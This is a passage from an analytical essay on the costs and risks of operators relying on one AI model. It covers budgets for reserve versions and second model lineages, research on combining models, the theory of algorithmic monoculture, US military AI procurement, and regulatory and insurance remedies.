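| Capacity for models that do little work | The amount of work each model must be ready to take over |
| Testing and integration | The number of models multiplied by the number of functions |
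| Staff | The same, plus drills |
| Security and contract reviews | The number of suppliers |
| Lost volume discounts | The share of work that leaves the main supplier |
| Work done by a model that isn't the best available | The share of work that model does, and how much worse it is |

A reserve version from the current supplier needs no new contract and usually doesn't affect the volume discount. A second lineage costs more to set up, but it does useful work every day.

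Adding models can quickly increase the amount of testing. An operator with three functions has three combinations to test if it uses one model, and nine if it uses three models that can each perform every function. It can write the correct answers once and use them for every model, but it has to adapt the prompts and tool connections to each. After a Claude outage on 2 June 2026, the software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) accepted that automatic switching between models could be worthwhile in some cases, but warned that it adds complexity and engineering work, and that each model needs its own continuing tests.

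### Serving rarely used models

Some critics of Anthropic's model retirements argue that most of the cost of serving an additional model is software upkeep. They say that processors can move to other work as demand for an old model falls, and that customers who pay in advance for dedicated capacity would cover its cost. Anthropic has said it may keep some retired models publicly available as it reduces the cost of doing so.

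Figures from Alibaba's cloud service suggest that rarely used models tie up processors, but better software can free most of them. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 779 models on about 30,000 processors. The least popular 94.1% of the models received only 1.35% of the requests but occupied 17.7% of the processors. A processor assigned to the popular models therefore handled about 16 times as many requests as one assigned to the rest.

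Sharing processors is difficult because a model has to be in a processor's memory before it can answer. An 80-gigabyte processor holds at most two models with 14 billion weights each. Loading only the busy models helps less than one might expect. If requests for each model arrive at random at a rate of λ per second, and each takes T seconds to answer, the expected share of models that are busy is:

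1 − e^(−λT)

In Alibaba's example, each model received a request about every 27 seconds and took about 17 seconds to answer. Nearly half the models were busy at any moment, so a system that waited for each answer to finish before switching models could fit fewer than three models on a processor.

The Aegaeon system can switch a processor from one model to another partway through an answer, after as little as one token. In tests, up to seven models shared a processor. Alibaba then used the system to run 47 models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights each, and reduced the number of processors they needed by 82%, from 1,192 to 213.

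That saving applies only to the 47 models, not to Alibaba's whole service. If the company achieved the same saving on all its rarely used models, it would free about 14.5% of its processors. The leading models are also much larger than those in the trial. When Xiang and colleagues required the first token within two seconds and later ones within 20 milliseconds, Aegaeon no longer outperformed an older method of sharing processors.

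Rarely used models can share a pool of processors because they seldom all need one at once. Sharing can make a reserve version's daily tests and drills cheap, but someone still has to keep processors free for a switchover. An operator that runs both models on its own machines can instead reuse the failed model's processors, as long as the machines still work.

### Prices of newer and older models

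Keeping an older version in service can mean paying more for worse work. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* estimates that Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical work priced by the token. The price per token fell by 20%, the price of rereading stored text fell by 60%, and Opus 5.5 uses fewer tokens per task. If the 20% cut were the only price change, a task would have to use 25% fewer tokens to cost 40% less.

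This is the seller's estimate, and the saving will vary with the work. If the estimate is right, an operator that kept a function on Opus 5 would pay about 67% more per task than one that moved to Opus 5.5.

Newer models aren't always cheaper. Opus 4.7 cost 30% to 40% more per task than Opus 4.6, although their token prices were the same, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*.

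A second lineage can also cost more or less than the first. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that running one set of tests on models from late 2025 cost $1,498 with Claude Opus 4.5, $1,201 with Gemini 3 Pro and $859 with GPT-5.1. Opus was the most expensive even though it used the fewest tokens. The cost of a finished task, including repairs, is therefore a better basis for comparison than the price of a token.

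### The quality cost of mixing models

An operator that divides its tasks between models can calculate the added failures by multiplying the number of tasks it moves by the difference in failure rates. For example, moving 200,000 tasks a day to a second model that fails on 1.2% of them instead of 1% adds 400 failures a day. The effect on quality is harder to predict when several models answer the same question and the operator combines their answers.

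In a *mixture of agents*, several models answer a question and another model writes a final answer based on theirs. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared a mixture of six models with six answers from the strongest of them. The test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a model judges how well answers follow instructions. The strongest model scored 53.1 alone. The mixture raised the score to 59.1, and the repeated answers raised it to 65.7, about twice the gain.

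The researchers tested three specialised models on general knowledge, coding and mathematics. In each subject, repeated answers from the best model beat all 13 mixtures. This assumes the operator knows which model is best for each question. When the researchers combined the subjects and used the model with the best average throughout, two mixtures beat it, by 0.17 and 0.35 percentage points.

Li and colleagues found that the quality and variety of the answers both improved the result, but quality had the stronger effect. In one test, they collected 30 answers from one model and then added a second model. Accuracy rose by about 2% when the second model was about as good as the first, and fell by more than 1.5% when it was somewhat weaker.

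Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and research from 2026 is mixed. In *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems*, Marjanović, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on difficult science questions. They tried sending each question to one model, taking a vote, and having a judge model choose an answer. Larger groups nearly always did worse than their best member, and most of the few gains came from groups within one model family, whereas an operator seeking separate lineages wants gains from combining different families. On Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three tests, the best single model scored 29.4% with one answer, and the best score was 36.5% when the judge chose among five answers from the same model. The models had no tools, and more elaborate ways of combining answers might do better.

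By contrast, *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that mixtures of four or more agents beat the best single model on a test of formal logic. With eight agents, the lead reached 14.28 percentage points.

The way a system combines answers may explain much of the disagreement. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, start with the average quality of a mixed team's answers, M, and the quality it would reach if someone always picked the best answer, O. A selector that captures a fraction s of the gap between them achieves:

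M + s(O − M)

If B is the quality of the best single model, mixing pays only if:

s > (B − M) / (O − M)

Suppose the best model gets 90% of tasks right, the team's models average 84%, and perfect selection among them would give 94%. The selector then has to close more than 60% of the gap between 84% and 94% for the team to beat its best model.

In a 42-task trial by Maryanskyy and colleagues, a mixed team of models had a win rate of 81% against a single model when judges chose one of the team's answers, but only 18% when a model blended the answers. A team of identical models scored 51% with the same judges. When the researchers used judges that had not helped choose the answers, the effects were 53% to 67% smaller but in the same direction.

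The quality of the added models matters too. In a small study, *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (Kim, 2026), one model answered 46.5% of 200 questions correctly on its own. Its score fell to 41.5% when it worked from the answers of three weaker models and rose to 62.0% when it worked from those of three stronger ones. Most of this gain didn't depend on variety, since the model scored 58.7% when shown one strong model's answer three times. That figure is an average over the three strong models, so repeating the best one's answer might have worked as well as the mixture.

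On this evidence, an operator shouldn't blend answers from models of unequal ability to improve quality. Mixing makes more sense when the operator can recognise a good answer, as it often can by running tests on code. For a reply to a customer's complaint, generating several answers from the best model is probably a better use of the money.

### An annual budget

Suppose the illustrative operator pays an average of 4 cents per task, so running everything on one model costs $14.6 million a year. It moves 20% of its tasks, or 200,000 a day, to a second lineage at the same price. It also keeps one reserve version of the first lineage, with guaranteed capacity for the operator's 400,000 most important daily tasks. All these figures are illustrative, chosen to give a round total.

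| Extra annual cost | Assumption | Second lineage | Reserve version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller volume discount | 0.1 cent more on each of the first lineage's 292 million tasks | $292,000 | None |
| Guaranteed capacity | $40,000 a month | None | $480,000 |
| Test runs | Two rounds of 100,000 runs for each model | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Staff for integration, tests and drills | Four people at $180,000 each | $540,000 | $180,000 |
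| Security and contract reviews | One new supplier | $200,000 | None |
| Lower quality | 146,000 more failures, at $2 per repair | $292,000 | None |
| Total | | $1,332,000 | $668,000 |

The portfolio costs an extra $2 million a year, about 14% of the original bill for models. Staff account for the largest share of the extra cost and test runs for almost none of it, so lower computing prices alone wouldn't make the portfolio cheap.

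The capacity fee could easily be wrong. Running 400,000 tasks a day all year would cost $5.84 million, and the operator pays only about 8% of that to reserve the capacity. A fee that low is realistic only if the supplier can use the processors for other customers until the operator needs them. If the operator had to pay for them in full whether it used them or not, the portfolio's extra cost would rise to $7.36 million.

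The second lineage's price also affects the total extra cost more than the lost discount does. If the second lineage cost 40% less per task than the first, it would save about $1.17 million and reduce the total to about $830,000. If it cost 40% more, the total would be about $3.17 million.

The budget assumes that the second lineage takes over some of the first lineage's work. If half of the second lineage's tasks were instead second checks on payments, the first lineage would still have to screen those payments, which would add about $1.5 million a year.

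The table leaves out the cost of upgrading slowly. If a new generation were 40% cheaper, each month's delay in moving all the work to it would forgo about $490,000 in savings. The operator could get most of that saving by moving customer service early, and could still wait to move its riskiest functions.

### When the extra cost pays for itself

The portfolio breaks even if the yearly loss it prevents, on average, equals its extra cost. If it guards against one large loss, the reduction needed in that loss's yearly probability is:

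extra cost / size of the loss = $2 million / $100 million = 2 percentage points

Lowering the chance of a $100 million loss from 3% a year to 1% would therefore be just enough to justify the expense. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results.

| Assumption changed | Extra annual cost | Loss | Reduction needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | $100 million | 2 |
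| Second lineage 40% cheaper | $0.83 million | $100 million | 0.8 |
| Second lineage 40% dearer | $3.17 million | $100 million | 3.2 |
| Reserve capacity paid in full | $7.36 million | $100 million | 7.4 |
| Smaller loss | $2 million | $20 million | 10 |
| Larger loss | $2 million | $500 million | 0.4 |

Whether the portfolio achieves the reduction depends on how likely the loss is with a single model, p, and what fraction of such losses the portfolio would prevent, f:

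reduction in probability = p × f

If p is 4% a year, the portfolio has to prevent at least half of these losses. If p is 1%, even a perfect portfolio can't lower it by two percentage points. Suppose 30% of the failures that could cause the loss would affect every model in the portfolio, as with the two fraud screeners in the worked example. The portfolio can then prevent at most 70% of the losses, so p must be at least 2.9%, or about once in 35 years. Failed switchovers would raise that threshold.

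The yearly probability of a $100 million loss, p, matters most because it is the hardest to estimate. An operator can get quotes for most of the costs and use its accounts to estimate the size of the loss, but its own history is too short to show how often rare disasters happen. Three years without such a loss rule out, with 95% confidence, only yearly probabilities above 63%. If the true probability could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, a portfolio that always prevented the loss could be worth anything from $100,000 to $10 million a year. The suspension of Fable and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic show that sudden withdrawals happen, but not how often one would cost this operator $100 million.

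The operator should also assess each part of the portfolio separately. To cover their costs, the reserve version needs to lower the probability by about 0.7 percentage points, and the second lineage needs to lower it by a further 1.3. If the reserve alone prevented most of the losses, the second lineage might not be worth adding.

Any money the portfolio saves during ordinary outages also offsets its cost. If it saved $500,000 a year that way, it would need to cut the chance of the large loss by only 1.5 percentage points, rather than 2, to break even.

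This calculation treats a 2% chance of losing $100 million as no worse than a certain loss of $2 million. That is reasonable for a company that could absorb the large loss. If the loss would bankrupt the company, it has good reason to pay more than the break-even price, as people do for fire insurance. The operator's $100 million loss also excludes what its customers and the public would lose.

### Cheaper measures

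A portfolio can be worth its cost to an operator with no other protection but not to one who already has a cheaper plan. Suppose the full portfolio costs $2 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $100 million loss by 2.5 percentage points, which is worth $2.5 million a year. A plan based on simple software and manual work costs $250,000 and lowers the chance by 1.5 points. Together they lower it by only 3 points, because they prevent many of the same losses. Adding the portfolio to the cheaper plan therefore gains 1.5 points, worth $1.5 million, which is less than the portfolio costs.

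Thoughtworks recommends that companies build simple substitutes for AI features. For example, if a search tool that uses AI to interpret questions fails, the company can return to keyword search and tell users that the advanced features are temporarily unavailable. Customers of the illustrative operator who want to check a balance or a delivery date could use a form connected directly to its database. The form doesn't depend on a model developer's decisions and is much easier to test than a language model.

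Thoughtworks also suggests using the same model through a different host. The operator can keep most of its prompts and tests and gains some protection if the first host fails. A second host doesn't protect against a fault in the model itself or an order that withdraws it everywhere.

Waiting is often the cheapest fallback for code changes. Developers can write urgent fixes themselves and leave the rest until the model is available again. Thoughtworks suggests that a company whose developers' output halves whenever the coding assistant fails may have a problem with its documentation and training. Better documentation would help during an outage, and it would also help developers understand and check the model's code on ordinary days.

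For fraud screening, the old rule-based software can handle payments that fit clear rules, but it will miss new kinds of fraud. A second model is easier to justify for tasks that depend on understanding free text and are too numerous for people to do. If all 890,000 daily customer-service tasks needed a written answer, staff who can redo 50,000 a day couldn't keep up.

Employees also need to practice manual procedures, but this can be cheap. If 20 employees each spent one day a quarter screening payments without AI, at $400 per employee per day, the operator would pay $32,000 a year. That expense would break even if it lowered the yearly probability of a $100 million loss by about 0.03 percentage points.

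## Why operators converge on one model, and what can counter it

An operator's budget doesn't include the harm its choice of model does to others. If one bank's fraud screener fails, its customers can use another bank for the day, unless that bank depends on the same model. Neither bank pays for all of this harm, so each can choose sensibly for itself and still leave customers without a bank they can use. A shared model can also leave its users worse off while it is working normally.

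### How a better algorithm can leave every firm worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the evaluators judge independently.

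Suppose three people apply, one excellent and two equally ordinary. These illustrative figures show how often each method puts the excellent candidate in each place.

| Method | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's own evaluator | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| The shared algorithm | 70% | 15% | 15% |

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on its list, so they miss the excellent candidate only when it ranks her last, which happens 15% of the time. If each firm uses its own evaluator, the firm that hires first misses her 40% of the time. When it does, the second firm's evaluator prefers her to the remaining ordinary candidate 70% of the time. That is the 60% of cases in which it ranks her first, plus half of the 20% in which it ranks her second, because in half of those the first firm has already hired the person ranked above her. Both firms therefore miss her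 only 12% of the time (40% × 30%).

Each evaluator is less accurate than the algorithm, but between them they find her 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the algorithm. The next table gives one firm's chance of hiring her.

| This firm uses | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 44% | 40.5% |
| The algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both therefore adopt it and end up with a 42.5% chance each, when they could have had 44%. The pair would do best if one firm used each method, because together they would find her 91% of the time. But the firm with the evaluator would have only a 40.5% chance, so it would switch to the algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey slower.

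They proved that, however accurate the evaluators are, some more accurate algorithm will have this effect if two conditions hold. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list is better on average than the second choice on the same list. The second is that the firm that hires second does better when the firm before it used a less accurate method. The model also assumes that both firms value the same people equally, know how accurate each method is, and have evaluators who err independently. Real recruiters who look for the same universities and employers on a CV make errors that are less independent.

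The effect depends on what kind of errors the rankings contain. In one standard model of ranking, sharing does no harm. In another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better using its rival's ranking than an independent one of equal accuracy. The problem also disappears if the shared algorithm is much better than the separate evaluators. In the example, sharing beats two separate evaluators once the algorithm puts the excellent candidate last less than 12% of the time.

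The losses Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated were small. With three firms and four candidates worth between 0 and 1, the average hire was worth about 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 with independent evaluators. In another case, the total value was about 4% lower with the shared algorithm.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, then proved that when no firm can gain by changing its method, the firms together get at least half the value of the best possible arrangement. This holds for any number of firms and methods. Their proof starts with the people each firm would hire in the best arrangement. If firms earlier in the order have already hired people worth half the total, the bound is met. Otherwise, most of the value is still available at each firm's turn, and a firm could get its part by switching method. Since no firm can gain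 by switching, the firms must already be doing at least that well.

In the example, the firms get 85/91, or 93%, of the best result. The guarantee requires that each method is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly, and that no hire costs a firm more than the person is worth. Kleinberg and Raghavan found cases where some hires were harmful and the firms' free choices turned a possible gain into a loss.

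### Why applicants may prefer the shared algorithm

Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, considered a market with many firms, where applicants can choose among offers. If the firms judge independently, an applicant has to impress only one of them. With enough firms, almost all the strongest applicants find a job, even if each firm judges badly on its own, provided that very large errors of judgement are rare. If the firms share an algorithm, they all make the same mistakes, so they hire some weaker applicants and miss some stronger ones.

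Applicants nevertheless do better on average with the shared algorithm. Anyone who scores above the cutoff gets an offer from every firm and can choose their favourite. When firms judge independently, an applicant's only offer may come from a firm they like less. The number of people hired is the same either way because the number of jobs is fixed. Strong applicants whom the algorithm underrates do worse under the shared algorithm, since no other firm will correct the mistake. Independent judgement also favours people who can send many applications.

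This doesn't contradict the simulation by Kim and colleagues, in which far more applicants went without an interview when firms used similar models. One applicant can take up many interviews but only one job. Peng and Garg assume that all firms want the same qualities, and they leave out the risk of a shared algorithm spreading a racial or social bias to every employer.

Both results apply when operators compete for the same things, such as employees or underpriced shares. Two banks don't compete to stop the same fraudulent payment, so sharing a screener doesn't harm them in this way, but it does create the danger that one failure will affect both.

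### Pressures specific to AI

AI operators have further reasons to make the same choice. When a model becomes clearly better or cheaper, it does so for all of them at the same time. If a rival cuts its costs by switching immediately, an operator that spends months on staged testing has to match the rival's prices while its own costs are still higher. The operator benefits from that caution only if the new model turns out to have a serious fault, which may not emerge for years.

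Model retirements also make operators switch at the same time. When a developer withdraws a version, everyone using it has to leave by the same date, and the easiest replacement is usually that developer's next model. Operators already have a contract with the developer and have put it through a security review, and their prompts may need little change.

In a 2024 survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, quoted by Willison (2024), companies most often said they changed models for security and safety (46%), price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%). Wanting a different model from everyone else was not among these reasons, which is understandable because most of the benefit would go to others.

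### How many suppliers companies use

The available figures show that the market is concentrated but that many large companies use more than one supplier. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) surveyed 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports that 78% of the companies used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's, so at least 22% must have used both. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* also cites a panel of about 1,000 companies in which about 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic, which implies that about 40% or more used both. But the panel counts any use, including office applications, so it is weak evidence about critical functions.

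OpenAI received about 56% of spending in the survey. The executives expected its share to be 53% in 2026, with 18% each for Anthropic and Google, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. At the expected 2026 shares, two dollars picked at random would go to the same one of these three developers about 35% of the time, compared with 33% in a market with three equal suppliers.

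Menlo's mid-2025 figures instead put Anthropic first, with 32% of companies' production use, followed by OpenAI with 25%, Google with 20% and Meta with 9%, according to BigDATAwire. As AI CERTs' *Evolving LLM Market* points out, a16z has invested in OpenAI and Menlo in Anthropic, and each investor's survey favours a developer it has money in. Both surveys could still be right, because a16z measured spending and Menlo measured use. Neither covers the models released since.

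A company with two suppliers may still have no reserve if it uses them for different work. According to *Andreessen Horowitz survey on enterprise AI*, OpenAI leads in chatbots, company search and customer service, while Anthropic is strong in software development and data analysis. If every company followed that pattern, one fault could still stop customer service everywhere, and another could put the same flaw into everyone's code. Researchers would learn more about monoculture by asking companies which model would take over each function, and when they last tried it, than by counting suppliers.

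### Whether turnover among the leaders helps

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests into one index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models led it, starting with Claude 3 Opus, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* takes this turnover as a sign of much fiercer competition.

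The number overstates the turnover among companies, because Epoch counts models. Among OpenAI's own models, o1 took the lead from o1-mini, and GPT-5 took it from o3-pro. By the scores in Epoch's table, four OpenAI models in a row led from December 2025 into June 2026. ProPakistani reported that month that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead by one point, Anthropic's first lead since June 2024. But Epoch's comparison of past leaders shows OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro still ahead, by 161.29 to 161.00. Gaps that small are well within the index's margin of error, but Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader.

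If every operator always moved to the leading model, each would switch about seven times a year. A fault in the leading model would affect them for seven weeks instead of a year, but they would still all fail together when it struck. They would also know each model less well. The 30 days that the illustrative operator needs at its 1% stage would take up more than half of a model's seven weeks in the lead.

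Turnover among the leading models protects operators if they respond to it at different speeds. Some will then use last year's leader, some this year's, and some a close competitor, so a fault in one model affects fewer of them. Market shares move slowly, which suggests that most companies don't switch every time the leader changes. Strong rivals also give an operator an alternative when its own supplier fails. A policy that makes everyone upgrade quickly would preserve that choice of suppliers but remove most of the variety in model age.

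### The US military's two policies

The US military has adopted such a policy and has also tried to spread its work over more suppliers. On 9 January 2026, the secretary of the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued a memorandum setting out an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). Its paragraph headed "AI Model Parity" requires the department's chief digital and AI office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release. This will be a primary criterion for future model purchases.

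The paragraph says that the department can't work with models that are months or years old, which makes a reserve hard to defend in a budget meeting. It doesn't order every unit to switch within 30 days, though, or forbid anyone to keep an older version in reserve. Elsewhere the memorandum tells officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It lists testing and certification among the areas where they should remove obstacles, and sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not fixed by law.

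Another paragraph could harm reserves without mentioning them, because it makes usage and effect on missions the main basis for deciding which AI systems to fund and which to drop. A reserve version gets little use until it is needed, so it would score badly on usage unless officials made an exception.

The memorandum also requires programme managers to insist on documented connections between components, so that another company can replace a component without the main contractor's help. With such connections, replacing Claude in Maven might have required less rebuilding.

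On 1 May the Department of War announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists preventing "AI vendor lock" as one aim. Emil Michael was already calling it irresponsible to rely on any one partner, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Anthropic was not included because of its dispute with the department, according to Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026).

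The eight companies provide fewer than eight lineages, with perhaps five main sources of models among them. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies, though both train some models of their own, and Oracle also mainly provides computing. SpaceX counts as a model developer because it now includes xAI, as Senator Warren's office's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) notes. Reflection is a newer company backed by NVIDIA, so the two companies' models may have something in common. Some of the eight companies were still negotiating their contracts when the department made the announcement. The department also didn't say how much work each company would get, and officers who can choose may mostly choose the same model.

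Together, the two policies would protect the military well if one company withdrew, but much less well against a weakness that the newest models share. OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 between December 2025 and April 2026, an average of 44 days apart. If the military took 30 days to adopt each one, it would be upgrading about two-thirds of the time. With several suppliers releasing at that pace, it would often be upgrading two or more lineages at once, and would have no familiar model to fall back on if those upgrades went wrong.

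A presidential directive in June added to both policies. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, it calls for rapid adoption of the most advanced models from multiple vendors. It also tells agencies to make sure nobody without prior approval can disable, degrade or modify an AI system the military depends on. This should prevent a supplier from withdrawing a version overnight, but waiting for approval could delay an urgent security fix.

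The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* (2026) points out that the directive also tells agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" contrary to the administration's policy. If several suppliers objected to the same use of their models, the government could lose them all for that one reason, even if the models came from separate lineages.

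### Remedies

Governments, regulators and insurers could all give operators reasons to avoid depending on one model. Existing measures differ in how much they demand.

| Remedy | What it requires now | Whether it covers AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement terms | US national security agencies are to use several vendors and control changes to their systems | Yes, but only for those agencies |
| The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms must assess how hard a technology supplier would be to replace, and have tested exit plans for critical or important functions | Yes, when a supplier provides the model as a digital service |
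| The UK's critical third parties regime | Suppliers the Treasury designates must test their resilience, report serious incidents and prepare for the end of their services | Only as part of a designated supplier's service |
| Insurance | Usually nothing; operators choose whether to buy it | Depends on the policy |
| Longer support for old versions | No general legal duty; developers' promises and contracts apply | Yes, if the developer has made such a promise |
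| Disclosure of lineage | The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data | Yes, for models on the EU market, with more time for older ones |

A buyer can comply with a procurement rule that requires several vendors by signing several contracts and then giving one vendor all the work. Two vendors can also sell the same model. A stronger rule would count lineages instead of vendors and require each replacement model to do the function's real work for one day every year. Governments buy enough AI to insist on this, but a small company has to accept a developer's standard terms.

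The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, comes closest to requiring a reserve. A firm must identify alternatives to any supplier behind a critical or important function and plan how to move the work. It must also consider whether a new contract would make it depend on a supplier it couldn't easily replace. But the rules cover suppliers and services, and don't require firms to check whether two models have a common origin. A bank could name the same Claude version on a second cloud as its alternative, which wouldn't have helped during the Fable suspension. It could also count reading through its plan in a meeting as a test.

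DORA also lets EU authorities oversee critical technology suppliers directly. Their first list of these suppliers, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. So if a bank uses Claude through Amazon, the authorities directly oversee Amazon's cloud business under DORA, but not Anthropic, which develops the model.

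**The UK regime.** Britain's rules, also in force since January 2025, put duties on the supplier, which helps because one bank can't inspect how a large developer runs its service. They apply only to suppliers designated by the Treasury, which can designate only those whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A year after the rules took effect, it had designated none. A designated supplier could satisfy much of the regime by showing that its data centres recover quickly, but its model could still give every bank the same wrong answer without an outage.

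Insurers could give operators a financial reason to use different models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 operators, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about ten claims a year and rarely more than 20. If all the operators depend on one model and fail together, it pays nothing in most years and then $10 billion at once. An insurer that understood this would charge more to cover users of the most popular model, so those operators would pay for part of the risk they add.

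Few insurers can price this risk yet, because they would need to know which models share a lineage. Some avoid it instead, and since January 2026 US insurers have had standard wording they can add to general liability policies to exclude harm from generative AI. Cover for a supplier's outage often starts only after eight hours or more, so it would pay nothing for a stoppage like Claude's, which lasted two and a half hours. An operator can also get a discount by falsely stating on the insurer's questionnaire that it keeps a reserve version, and the insurer may not find out until the operator makes a claim.

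**Longer support.** If developers had to keep old versions in service for, say, two years after release, operators could qualify a reserve before its retirement date. But a developer could technically comply while providing too little capacity for anyone to switch to the old version. Longer support would also cost developers money, which they would eventually pass on to customers. And if most operators kept the same old version, their reserves would form a second monoculture.

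**Disclosure.** Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of new general-purpose models to summarise their training data. The official template includes questions about whether they built on another model and which models' outputs they used for training. Truthful answers would fill in several "unknown" entries in an operator's record of ties, but a developer can still describe its sources too broadly for anyone to compare them with a rival's.

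Disclosure and exit rules are more useful together, because an operator needs a replacement without the same fault and practice in switching to it. Regulators could impose both kinds of rule without telling operators which model to buy.

### The case for leaving the choice to the market

The best argument against any of these rules is that buyers are already spreading their work. In Menlo's surveys, OpenAI's share of company use fell from 50% to 34% in 2024 and to 25% by mid-2025, though no rule limited it. Buyers with different needs also have reason to choose different suppliers. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, found that four developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese company Z.AI) offered the best available combinations of capability and cost per task.

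A rule that required variety could make things worse. Operators would have to give some work to models that do it less well, and experiments on mixing models suggest that this can lower quality. Suppliers might meet the rule with models that differ in name only. Large developers could handle the paperwork more easily than new ones, which would reduce the variety that the rule was meant to protect. Officials would also have to decide which models count as different, while researchers still disagree about how to measure difference.

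The theory also gives some support to this view. Kleinberg and colleagues' limit on the loss holds without a regulator, and Peng and Garg's applicants do better on average with a shared algorithm. But neither result covers a breakdown that stops every firm at once. Leaving the choice to the market is reasonable for customer service, where an operator and its customers bear most of the damage. It is harder to justify for payments or defence, because people who had no part in choosing the model would suffer if every operator failed on the same day.
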